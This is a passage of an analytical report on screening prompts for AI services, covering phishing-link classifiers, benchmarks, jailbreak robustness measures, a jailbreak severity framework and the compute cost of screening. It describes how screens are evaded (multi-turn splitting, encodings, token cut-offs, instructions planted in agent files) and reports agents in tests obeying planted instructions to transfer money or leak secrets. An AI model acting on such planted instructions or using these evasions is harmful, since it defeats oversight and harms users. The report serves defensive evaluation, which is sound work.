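Grok with six examples had the best accuracy, 94.1%, but the examples more than doubled its false alarms. Ismail and colleagues' decision trees raised far fewer false alarms and missed far fewer malicious links on addresses partly from the same collection. The trees had the advantage of training on that collection, but they also don't require calling a large model.

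Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested samples of 1,000 addresses, of which only ten were phishing. In the worst case, Claude, prompted without examples, caught nine of the ten but also flagged 118 legitimate addresses. In the best case, Grok caught nine and flagged 23 legitimate addresses. Depending on the model and sample, between 7% and 28% of flagged addresses were phishing. They call this performance robust, but that is hard to accept for any service that blocks the addresses it flags.

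Giving the model more time to reason helps somewhat. In *Eliciting Least-to-Most Reasoning for Phishing URL Detection*, Trikilis and Rashid (2026) had models break the problem into smaller questions. In each round, the model writes one question about the address, answers it in 80 to 100 words and estimates the likelihood of phishing as a percentage. It stops when the estimate passes an upper or lower threshold. If the estimate has passed neither after ten rounds, the address counts as phishing. In one case, a phishing address scored 25% at first and 90% after six rounds.

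Trikilis and Rashid tested their method with four models on 1,000 addresses from each of three public collections, half of them phishing. The F1 score averaged 0.904, against 0.873 when the models answered in one step with a single example. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 0.962. The supervised classifier URLTran scored 0.99 on every collection, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the method consistently beats supervised classifiers. Unlike the language models, URLTran had been trained on labelled addresses.

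The paper gives no separate error rate for legitimate addresses. Its counts of correct answers imply that Gemini made between 35 and 46 mistakes per 1,000 addresses, so it could have flagged anywhere from none to about 9% of the legitimate ones. The rule for undecided cases makes errors more likely to be false alarms. It also makes the hardest addresses the slowest to classify, since ten rounds can produce 1,000 words of output about a single link.

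### Judging the page

A page classifier can work from the HTML, the code that defines a page's text, forms and links. Dalton and colleagues trained several classifiers on both addresses and HTML. They set each one to catch 90% of the phishing pages in their full benchmark, in which 24% of pages were phishing. The precision they report implies that, at that setting, a fine-tuned encoder flagged about 0.7% of legitimate pages and a linear classifier about 3.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given no examples, flagged about 2%.

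Brand matching checks whether a page's domain belongs to the company that the page appears to represent. The screen loads the page, takes a screenshot and identifies the company from the logo or design. A page that looks like a bank's login page but is on a domain the bank doesn't own is probably phishing. The method works only for brands that the detector knows, and it doesn't help with pages that imitate no brand.

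In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) compared two brand-matching detectors, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, with language models that received each page's address, HTML and screenshot. They used 19,131 phishing pages and 243 legitimate sites, and had expanded the reference lists of both brand matchers.

| Detector | Phishing caught | Legitimate sites flagged | Legitimate sites "uncertain" | Seconds per legitimate site |
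|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 22.2% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 2.9 |
| Qwen | 65.2% | 1.2% | 30.9% | 5.5 |
| Phishpedia | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 1.2 |
| PhishIntention | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 3.3 |

GPT-4.1's false-positive rate depends on how the service handles uncertain verdicts. If the service also blocks sites that GPT-4.1 is uncertain about, it blocks a quarter of the legitimate sites. The brand matchers rarely made false alarms but missed most phishing pages. One reason is that PhishIntention, one of these matchers, needs both a logo and a login form, and fewer than half of the phishing pages had both.

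Every legitimate site that GPT-4.1 or Gemini flagged asked visitors for data, so legitimate login pages are likely to cause false alarms. The test included only 243 legitimate sites, so each false alarm changes the false-positive rate by 0.4 percentage points. Those sites also belong to brands that phishers imitate, so they poorly represent the schools and small shops that people might ask a chatbot about.

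Ji and Kim also tested which parts of a page help a model name the brand that it imitates. Gemini's results at the setting that minimises randomness were typical of the better models:

| What Gemini received | Brand named correctly |
|---|---|
| Address | 30.2% |
| HTML | 71.9% |
| Logo | 83.8% |
| Screenshot | 94.5% |
| Screenshot and address | 94.6% |
| Screenshot, address and HTML | 93.7% |

The screenshot provided nearly all the useful information, and adding the HTML made the result slightly worse. Ji and Kim found that words in the HTML and address could mislead a model that would have identified the brand from the screenshot. They recommend starting with the screenshot and using the HTML only when the screenshot isn't enough.

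The address is still useful evidence of phishing despite the 30.2%. Many phishing addresses never mention the brand, so a model can't name it from the address alone. But once the model has identified the brand from the screenshot, the address shows that the page is on the wrong domain.

The times above exclude loading the page, which may no longer be available. Ji and Kim's crawler, which ran every minute, reached only two-thirds of the 445,011 phishing addresses that an industry group had reported, because servers had shut down or could not be found. An error page is little evidence either way, since the link may have been dangerous an hour earlier or the server may be hiding the page from automated visitors.

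In *MemoPhishAgent* (2026), a language model chooses tools to investigate a link and draws on a memory of earlier cases. This approach did better than versions that used a single prompt or a fixed sequence of steps. It suits links that a faster check has found suspicious, though a hostile page may be designed to manipulate the model judging it.

### Will the agent accept the link?

If a web agent has no separate link classifier, its own language model decides whether to open a link. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models make that decision. It contains 61,845 attack instances built from real malicious websites in seven categories, including phishing, fraud, malware and hacked sites. The links appear in ten invented scenarios, such as tracking a package, ordering food or checking the weather.

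The researchers kept each malicious site's registered domain and disguised the parts of the address that the domain's owner can choose freely. They put the resulting link in a short request, warned 12 models about possible attacks, and asked them to judge it. They counted an attack as successful if the model's written answer accepted the link. The average success rate ranged from 32.9% against GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9% against Mixtral 8x7B.

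The lower end of that range partly reflects how Kong and colleagues built the benchmark. When a set of disguises worked less than 10% of the time against a model in some scenario, they used another model to rewrite it. Before the rewriting, the average success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 14%. The published figures therefore apply to attackers who adapt to their target, and ordinary malicious links might succeed less often. Most of the 12 models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

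Larger models generally accepted fewer malicious links. Llama 3, for example, accepted about 36% with 70 billion parameters and about 51% with eight billion. Addresses with words suggesting the site was trustworthy succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% for those that imitated a well-known site. The length of the subdomain and the domain's ending also affected the success rate.

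Attacks succeeded most often in the weather scenario, at 82.9%. They succeeded less often in the food delivery and package tracking scenarios, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the money and personal details involved. That is plausible, but each scenario had its own set of link disguises, which may explain some of the difference.

Kong and colleagues then built URLGuard, a filter that judges links before the agent acts on them. They started with Llama 2 7B, one of the most easily fooled models, and fine-tuned it on only 280 labelled links, half of them harmless. All the malicious ones used variations of disguises from the online shopping scenario. In the other nine scenarios, the average share of malicious links accepted fell from about 98% to 17%. It fell to 0% in four of them, but URLGuard still accepted 61% of malicious links in the music scenario and 70% in the weather scenario.

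This is a large improvement for so little training data, and it suggests that the original model lacked knowledge of deceptive addresses rather than the ability to recognise them. But Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether URLGuard generalises to more kinds of attack. The requests in the nine test scenarios covered different subjects from those in the training data, but both sets disguised the same three parts of the address.

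The paper also reports no false-positive rate. It tested URLGuard only on malicious links, so a filter that rejected every link would have scored perfectly. An operator can't tell from these results whether URLGuard would let a customer's genuine parcel-tracking link through.

### How prompts differ from the test sets

Most of these tests give the classifier a bare address or page, but a prompt usually surrounds the link with text. About half of their examples are phishing, while most links that people paste are presumably harmless. Dalton and colleagues measured the effect of this second difference by changing the share of phishing pages in their benchmark. The table shows each classifier's precision when it catches 90% of the phishing pages.

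| Classifier | 24% phishing | 1% phishing | 0.05% phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 21.9% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 97.5% | 54.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.5% | 41.5% | 3.9% |

At the lowest rate, even the best classifier raised about ten false alarms for every phishing page it caught. Ismail and colleagues estimate that roughly 1% of real incoming email is phishing. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for links in prompts. It could be lower because people choose what to paste, or higher in a service that invites them to check suspicious messages.

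Many collections also contain bad or outdated examples. When Dalton and colleagues cleaned two sets of phishing pages, they removed 66% of the phishing examples from one and 44% from the other, often because the page was an error message or a takedown notice. A classifier trained on such data could learn that "404 Not Found" is a sign of phishing. The 2025 survey *From Past to Present* reports that collections often concentrate on English-speaking targets and familiar platforms. A screen for a service in Vietnam or Kenya might therefore do considerably worse than its published score.

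The text around a link can change the right verdict. If someone writes that her bank asked her to confirm her password through a link, that suggests phishing even when the address looks ordinary. A security analyst who asks about the same link needs an answer rather than a refusal. A classifier that receives only the address treats both prompts alike. Giving it the whole prompt could help it use this context, but a false story might then lead it to the wrong verdict.

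No published study appears to measure how well a screen classifies links inside real user prompts. MalURLBench puts links in prompts, but the prompts are invented and every link is malicious. *MemoPhishAgent* used real links from social media, but people's reasons for posting there differ from their reasons for consulting a chatbot. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) counts malicious addresses in code that language models generate, not in user prompts. *WildChat* (2024) contains real conversations that could supply the missing prompts, but its analysis of unsafe content covers toxicity and jailbreaks.

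To measure a link classifier's error rates, an operator would have to sample links from live traffic and save each page within minutes of the prompt arriving. An old chat log would be hard to use because many of the phishing pages it links to will have disappeared. The operator would also have to leave out private links, such as password resets.

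## How screens are evaded, and how robustness is measured

Error rates on ordinary traffic are a poor guide to how well a screen will stop an attacker. Unlike honest users, attackers word their prompts to get past the screen. They can often tell whether an attempt worked, and they can try again.

### Why attacks get through

Many screens receive less text than the main model does. A chatbot's main model processes the whole conversation, but Google Cloud states that its Model Armor screen inspects each prompt and response separately and keeps no history. A request spread over several messages can pass every check if each message looks harmless by itself. Kumari reports that Microsoft described such an attack in 2024 and said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

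Model Armor also doesn't support audio, video, or prompts that combine text and images in one request. Where image screening isn't available, the service returns a failure code, which a carelessly written application might treat as a pass. Many small encoders process only a fixed number of tokens. If the limit is 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters, the classifier never receives the rest of a longer document unless the operator splits it into pieces.

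A screen may also fail to interpret text that the main model can. Kumari notes that a model can often work out a request hidden by coded language, unusual spelling or translation. Google Cloud says Model Armor doesn't decode text in Base64 (a common way of writing data as letters and digits), hexadecimal, URL encoding or ciphers. An operator could decode such text before screening it, but only for encodings that someone has anticipated. Blocking all encoded text would catch more attacks but also annoy programmers, who have good reasons to paste it. Disguises can also make the main model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker, as they did in Anthropic's tests.

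Finally, a classifier learns from past attacks, but attackers change their methods. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter of the AI safety company Gray Swan warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A classifier trained mainly on persona scripts would have few examples of that style. Attackers can also study a private copy of an open classifier without leaving a trace in the operator's logs.

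### A test on files written for agents

Several of these causes may have contributed to a result from November 2026. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied coding agents that read files in which an attacker has planted instructions. For each of 19 such tasks, they joined all the files into one text and gave it to two classifiers, which cut each text off at 512 tokens. They also tested three plain jailbreak strings, to check that the classifiers were working, and five samples of data that an agent might send out. Four samples contained invented secrets or customer records, and the fifth was a harmless summary.

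| Classifier | File bundles flagged | Data samples flagged | Jailbreak strings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, run directly | 0 of 19 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Prompt Guard 2, run through LlamaFirewall | 0 of 19 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| ProtectAI | 0 of 19 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

LlamaFirewall is a framework that combines classifiers with checks on an agent's behaviour. When run directly, Prompt Guard 2 gave every bundle at least a 0.991 probability of being benign, so changing the threshold modestly would not have helped. Its zero in the middle column is correct under Meta's definition, because customer records contain no attempt to override instructions.

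Singh and Srinivasa give several reasons not to generalise from the 19 misses. The classifiers received bundles of files rather than isolated attack instructions, and some of those instructions may have come after the cut-off. The researchers didn't keep the records needed to check this for the LlamaFirewall runs, and didn't note the exact model versions. The three jailbreak strings show only that the classifiers respond to those strings, not why the bundles passed.

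Meta's definition may be part of the explanation. The planted text that Singh and Srinivasa reproduce is worded as ordinary project procedure and doesn't mention overriding anything. But their test can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the cut-off.

They also tested LlamaFirewall's Prompt Guard scanner in a simulated bank, where it checked the result of each tool call before the agent received it. The scanner passed all 26 results, including eight that contained planted instructions. In four of the six attack runs, the agent received those instructions and transferred money to the attacker, just as it did without the scanner. In the other two runs, the agent never received the instructions, so those runs are not evidence that it can resist them.

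This small test covered one LlamaFirewall component on three tasks, and Singh and Srinivasa draw no general conclusion about the framework. But Prompt Guard 2 also missed nearly all the indirect injections in Datta and Rajasekar's test, so an operator should not rely on it to find instructions planted in documents.

### What a fixed list of attacks leaves out

A defence can do well on one set of attacks and fail on a slightly broader one, even if nobody is trying to beat it. In another of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, an agent leaked secrets to an approved web service in two of 14 attack runs. It leaked in none when a filter blocked any outgoing request containing a complete line from the secrets file. On a larger set of tasks, the filter missed leaks in two of 36 runs, both on the same task, because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. The attacker hadn't adapted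 to the filter, and the planted text hadn't asked for the value alone.

A screen's score on old attacks can be almost irrelevant against an attacker who adapts. Suppose a screen catches 990 of 1,000 known attacks. The measured attack success rate is 1%, but someone who finds one of the ten missed attacks can keep reusing it, and their prompts will nearly always pass the screen.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how heavily measured robustness depends on who chooses the attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers used more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Against each model, they ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They called a combination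 a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, and the expert-guided search found 385. If each jailbreak was a separate combination of techniques, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Both searches used the same pool of techniques on the same model, so a tester could publish very different success rates for one system depending on the search method.

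Neither search found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that their safeguards withstand simple combinations of public techniques, but not that they withstand new ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic may also have dealt with some of the techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit during their earlier work together.

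### Comparing the measures

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful result. Kumari gives a rate of 4.4% for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The roughly 440 successful prompts might all use one strategy or hundreds of different ones.

Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts counts distinct strategies instead of successful prompts. Hours to first success measures how long someone works before finding one. The three measures can rank the same screens differently. In this invented example, testers spend 500 hours and make 10,000 attempts against each of two screens:

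| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 200 | 20 |
| Distinct strategies behind them | 1 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hours to first success | 100 | 5 |

Attacks succeed against screen B a tenth as often as against screen A, but B is much easier to break. It has at least ten separate weaknesses, whereas one repair might fix A. A is the better choice against a determined attacker.

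An attack success rate should also be compared with the rate when there is no defence. In Singh and Srinivasa's first set of tasks, half of the 14 attack runs did no harm even without a defence, so a useless screen would have appeared to stop half the attacks. MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, measures how far a system's safety score falls under jailbreak attacks. It calls this drop the Resilience Gap and reports that all 39 models it tested scored lower under attack than normally. An operator could run such a test with the screen on and off to see how much the screen contributes.

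An attack success rate of zero may mean little if the test is small. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that the true rate could be as high as about 19% when 14 runs produce no successes, and about 8% when 36 runs produce none. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones they tested.

The attack success rate also depends on how researchers count the screen's own failures. Singh and Srinivasa tested a guard that sometimes asks a language model for a verdict and blocks the action if it gets no valid one. The model failed to return a valid verdict in 12 runs across several set-ups, apparently because it used up its token limit on reasoning. With the guard as the only defence, four of 12 planned attack runs did harm, four did none and four had no valid verdict. The success rate is 33% if researchers count those last four as successful blocks, 50% if they leave them out, and 67% if they assume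 all four attacks would otherwise have worked. Singh and Srinivasa reported 50%, with 67% as the upper limit.

Grading mistakes can matter just as much. In a separate test, the automatic check found five encoded leaks, and later decoding of the saved messages found three more. Two of the three missed leaks happened with only a guard in place, so the guard at first seemed to have stopped two attacks that had succeeded.

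Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan reports how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. According to iAfrica, injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, those rates would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attempt. Attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence probably understates what a skilled attacker can do with more attempts. These figures are for models rather than screens, but the same calculation applies to screens.

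The number of vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts is a suitable measure for tests in which people adapt, but automation can distort it. A tester who scripts thousands of variations on a failed idea lowers the rate without making the screen safer. Measuring the hours to first success avoids this problem, but it can leave out everyone who failed. In the red-teaming of Anthropic's newest classifiers, less than 2% of the total time was spent on the one high-risk discovery.

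FAR.AI measures effort in money. Its search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,200 it reports for those models is only a lower limit. Cost is probably the most useful of these measures for an operator who wants to know which attackers a screen will deter, but it can drop suddenly if someone publishes a working method.

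### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement over one jailbreak led Anthropic to take Fable 5, a leading model, offline. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the US think tank CNAS, officials heard within days of the model's release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The researchers had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from the model, including those in the United States. Anthropic then cut off all public access, perhaps because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

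The suspension lasted about 18 days, after which Anthropic restored access worldwide.

The published accounts agree that someone reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards but differ on the details. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, names only Amazon, while CNAS mentions several companies. AI Frontiers calls the jailbreak "alleged" and, like Anthropic, "narrow". A decision to suspend the model should depend on how much the jailbreak would have helped a real attacker, which none of the accounts establishes.

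### Rating a single jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic noted that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* points out that the framework is strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the framework.

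The Forum's framework scores four components from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | About as much help as the model would give without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person must steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
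| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The framework adds the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use should therefore not get a high rating if it adds no new capability. Ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with jailbreaks that score 0, which may still be harmful.

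Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The comparison includes other companies' models, so weak safeguards at one company can lower the rating of a jailbreak at another. That makes sense as a measure of added danger, since an attacker could use the weaker model instead. But it means a lower rating doesn't always reflect a better screen.

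Anthropic's draft has five levels and assigns the lowest if a jailbreak provides no capability gain. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the company has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Both scales could have helped Anthropic and the US government discuss the June jailbreak in the same terms. They rate a jailbreak only after someone has found it and don't estimate how many others remain, so neither can measure how robust a screen is. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft before then.

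### How defenders respond

The most direct response to a successful attack is to add it to the training data. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju described an automated version of this in a conference talk in October 2026. According to the abstract published by SecWest, his system uses AI agents to generate new attacks and run them against the live classifier. It then retrains the classifier on the attacks that got through and the legitimate prompts it blocked. A new version replaces the old one only if recall does not drop and false positives stay within a fixed limit.

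The false-positive budget rules out versions that catch more attacks only by flagging more of everything. If the budget is 0.1% of harmless prompts, a version that flags 0.3% of them would stay out of use even if it caught every recent attack. The recall requirement also guards against a classifier that learns the new attacks but forgets the old ones.

The abstract reports no error rates, so it isn't clear how well the method works. Its attacks are limited to what the agents can invent, and Bolloju acknowledges the problem of sorting out false positives among so many machine-generated findings. Retraining may also fix only one style of attack, much as Shire and Kim's added examples fixed false alarms on one style of harmless prompt. A fair test would use attacks written after the retraining by people or agents who had no part in it. Companies can get some of these from outsiders. For example,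 Anthropic has a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Checking the whole conversation addresses attacks spread over several messages. The Singapore government's judge does this. A Model Armor customer could probably approximate it by submitting recent messages as one text, within the service's token limits. But an innocent early message can make later ones look suspicious.

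Singh and Srinivasa measured an extreme version of that problem. They tested a rule that refused all web requests and shell commands once an agent had tried to open the secrets file. The rule stopped both encoded leaks that had succeeded without it. But in two harmless runs, it refused all five web requests and all five shell commands, at least four of which only encoded a public file. Neither run finished within its ten-step limit. A classifier that considered what the agent was sending might do better, but it would have to recognise encoded secrets.

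Checks during generation help with disguised requests because a probe can draw on the main model's interpretation of the request, while a separate prompt classifier has to decode the request on its own. For an agent, the check must also come before each action. Singh and Srinivasa point out that scanning a file before the agent receives it can prevent a later bank transfer, but by the time there is a bank confirmation to scan, it is too late to undo the transfer.

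## Does screening save accelerator time?

Vendors sell input screening partly as a way to save computing power. Song and Wang (2026), in *Guardrails at the gateway*, say that Google's Model Armor blocks prompt injections, jailbreak attempts and malicious URLs "before they waste TPU/GPU cycles" (a TPU is Google's own kind of accelerator). In their set-up, the load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, rejects a bad prompt before it reaches the machine that runs the model. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer whose guardrail blocks a prompt pays for the check but not for the main model. Infor is a business software company whose platform includes Amazon's screen. Its *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* gives a sample response for a blocked prompt that lists zero input and output tokens.

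These claims are about right for a single blocked prompt, but they leave out the computation needed to check all the other prompts. A customer's bill is also a poor guide to accelerator use, because the customer pays the same whether the model never started or AWS threw its work away. AWS says that the model's inference is "discarded" after a block, which could mean either.

### The break-even condition

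Call the main model's work on an average request 1, and measure everything else against it. Let s be the cost of screening one prompt, b the share of prompts that the screen blocks, and g the main-model work that each block avoids. The net saving per prompt is then

net saving = b × g − s

Screening saves accelerator time only if b × g is greater than s, where b is the share of prompts blocked, g is the time each block avoids, and s is the time needed to screen a prompt. Suppose screening takes 1% of the time of an average request and each block avoids 80% of that time. A screen that blocks 2% of prompts then reduces total accelerator time by 0.6%, while one that blocks 0.5% increases it by 0.6%.

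A rule of thumb that Cunningham and colleagues use gives a rough value for s. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. For a large model that uses only some of its parameters on any one token, only those active parameters count. If the screen processes the prompt once and generates nothing, the twos cancel and

s = (screen's parameters / main model's active parameters) × (prompt tokens / (prompt tokens + reply tokens))

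An encoder with 86 million parameters, the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2, might screen prompts for a main model with 49 billion active parameters. For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the encoder performs 86 billion operations and the main model 98 trillion, so s, the ratio of the two, is about 0.09%. If a blocked prompt would have needed as much work as an average one, the encoder saves as much computation as it uses when it blocks about one prompt in 1,140.

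Other combinations give very different answers. All of these assume 500 tokens each way:

| Screen | Main model's active parameters | s | Share of prompts it must block if g = 1 | If g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 49 billion | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 86 million parameters | 8 billion | 0.54% | 0.54% | 1.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 49 billion | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 25% | 25% | 50% |

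The CTO head took only 8 milliseconds per request, but it runs on a model of about four billion parameters. In front of the larger model, it would have to block one prompt in 25 to save as much accelerator time as it uses. A judge that also processes a long policy and writes out its reasons would use more accelerator time.

Even for the combination with the lowest screening overhead, any saving in accelerator time depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the encoder catches 90% of them, it blocks attacks that make up 0.09% of traffic. Blocking them would save just enough accelerator time to offset the screening, and any further saving would come from refusing honest users.

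The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers use far more compute than they save. On the figures from Sharma and colleagues, they add about 23% to the main model's compute and would save only 0.38%, even if every refusal saved all the compute of an average request. To make up the difference, each refused request would have to need about 60 times as much compute as an average one. The 23% includes the classifier that checks replies, so it overstates the compute used to screen prompts. But even if the input classifier accounted for only a tenth of it, that classifier would use six times as much compute as it could save. Anthropic built the system to keep people from getting help with weapons, and it should be judged on how well it does that.

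Operation counts only approximate accelerator time. The two-operations rule leaves out work that grows with context length, so it underestimates the computation for long prompts. It also counts a prompt token the same as a reply token, although a reply token usually takes more accelerator time. Prefill keeps the accelerator's arithmetic units busy, but during decode the accelerator has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every step, which leaves those units idle much of the time unless the service is generating replies for many users at once.

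An encoder processes only the prompt, so on a busy chip its share of accelerator time is probably below 0.09%. If the operator reserves an accelerator for the encoder and the chip sits idle most of the day, the share could be much higher. An encoder that runs on an ordinary processor uses no accelerator time, though the processor still costs money.

A customer who rents both the screen and the model has to compare prices instead. Google Cloud lists Model Armor at $0.10 per million tokens beyond the first three billion each month, so screening a 500-token prompt costs $0.00005. If the main model cost $1 per million prompt tokens and $5 per million reply tokens (invented prices), an average request would cost $0.003. Screening its prompt would add about 1.7%, roughly 19 times the encoder's share of the operations. The customer would save money only if Model Armor blocked more than 1.7% of prompts,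 or about 3.3% if it screened replies as well.

### What a blocked prompt would have cost

Blocking the prompt in Song and Wang's example would save very little accelerator time. The prompt is one line asking for help threatening a neighbour, and without Model Armor the model answers with a short, polite refusal. If the prompt and refusal total about 50 tokens, blocking the prompt avoids only 5% of the work of a 1,000-token request. At that value of g, even the 86-million-parameter encoder would have to block about 1.8% of traffic to save any accelerator time. Song and Wang give a better reason for blocking. In the security logs, a refusal by the model looks like a successful request, while a block records which policy the prompt violated.

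Jailbreak prompts are often longer than that, but main models refuse many of them without an input filter. In Unit 42's test, the model refused 109 of 123 this way. For a 500-token prompt and a 30-token refusal, g is 0.53 if every token counts equally. If each reply token takes ten times as long as a prompt token, g falls to about 0.15, because a short refusal already avoids most of the slow work. But s also falls, to about 0.016%, so the share of prompts that the encoder must block only drops from 0.17% to 0.11%. A model that reasons at length before it refuses would raise g, since the reasoning takes accelerator time even if the user never sees it.

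A block saves much more if the prompt would have started a long agent run. Suppose the average request is a single exchange, but a blocked prompt would have led an agent to call the model 40 times, with each call needing about as much work as an average request. Then g is 40, and the encoder breaks even if it blocks one such prompt in about every 46,000 it screens. If every request to the service starts a run that long, the average request is also 40 times as large, so a block saves only one average request and g is 1. Screening the user's first message still takes little compute relative to the average request, because s shrinks as the average request grows.

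Screening uses more accelerator time if the service also checks every web page and tool result that the agent receives. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in the company's toolkit for building agents run only for the first agent in a chain. That limits the accelerator time spent on screening, but an input guardrail can't stop a run that goes wrong halfway through.

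Fallback reduces the saving because another model then processes the request. If the weaker model needs half as many operations per token, a block before the main model starts has a g of 0.5 rather than 1. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also describes extra work when a service uses a prompt cache, which stores the intermediate results of prefill so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again at every turn. The fallback model has no cached results for that conversation, so it must process it from the beginning. Anthropic lets customers pay for the retry as though the cache already held the conversation, which lowers the bill but doesn't reduce the work the accelerators do.

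A late block can increase the total work. Suppose a classifier stops the main model halfway through a 500-token reply, after the model has processed 750 tokens, including the prompt. If the application isn't streaming the reply to the user, Anthropic's API discards the partial text and the fallback model answers from the start. If the fallback model uses half as much compute per token, its 1,000 tokens add as much work as 500 tokens on the main model. The request has then used 25% more work than it would have without screening, so g is −0.25.

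Anthropic tries to avoid repeating this on every turn. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. One false alarm can therefore reduce accelerator time for the rest of the conversation, but only because a weaker model answers questions that no classifier flagged.

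Blocked users also try again, and editing the message first often helps, according to Anthropic's help page. If 60% of blocked users get their full answer on a second attempt, a block saves at most 40% of a request on average. Attackers make the saving harder to count. If an attacker sends 20 versions of a jailbreak and the screen blocks the first 19, a dashboard that counts each block as one average request saved will show 19 requests saved. Without the screen, he might have got his answer on the first attempt and stopped, in which case the screen saved nothing and the service ran 20 checks.

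### Useful work lost to false alarms

The share blocked, b, includes harmless prompts, so a less accurate screen can appear to save more accelerator time. With attacks at one in 1,000, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the 86-million-parameter encoder blocks 1.09% of prompts. If g is 1, the formula gives a net saving of 1.0%, but more than nine-tenths of the blocked prompts are harmless.

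The lost answers need their own term. Let v be the value of an answer to an honest user, in the same units as the cost of a request. With π, R and F again standing for the base rate, recall and false-positive rate, the net benefit becomes

net benefit = π × R × g − s − (1 − π) × F × (v − g)

A false alarm saves g but loses v. If v is three times g, the apparent saving of 1.0% becomes a loss of about 2.0%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% would cut that loss to about 0.1%. The formula leaves out the harm a successful attack might do. Preventing that harm is usually the real reason to run a screen, and it can easily justify a small loss of computing power. Still, b × g − s is a poor measure on its own because it counts false alarms as savings.

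If a harmless prompt goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, v is the difference in value between the weaker model's answer and the stronger model's. This difference may be close to zero for a recipe and large for a difficult piece of code.

### Screening first or alongside the model

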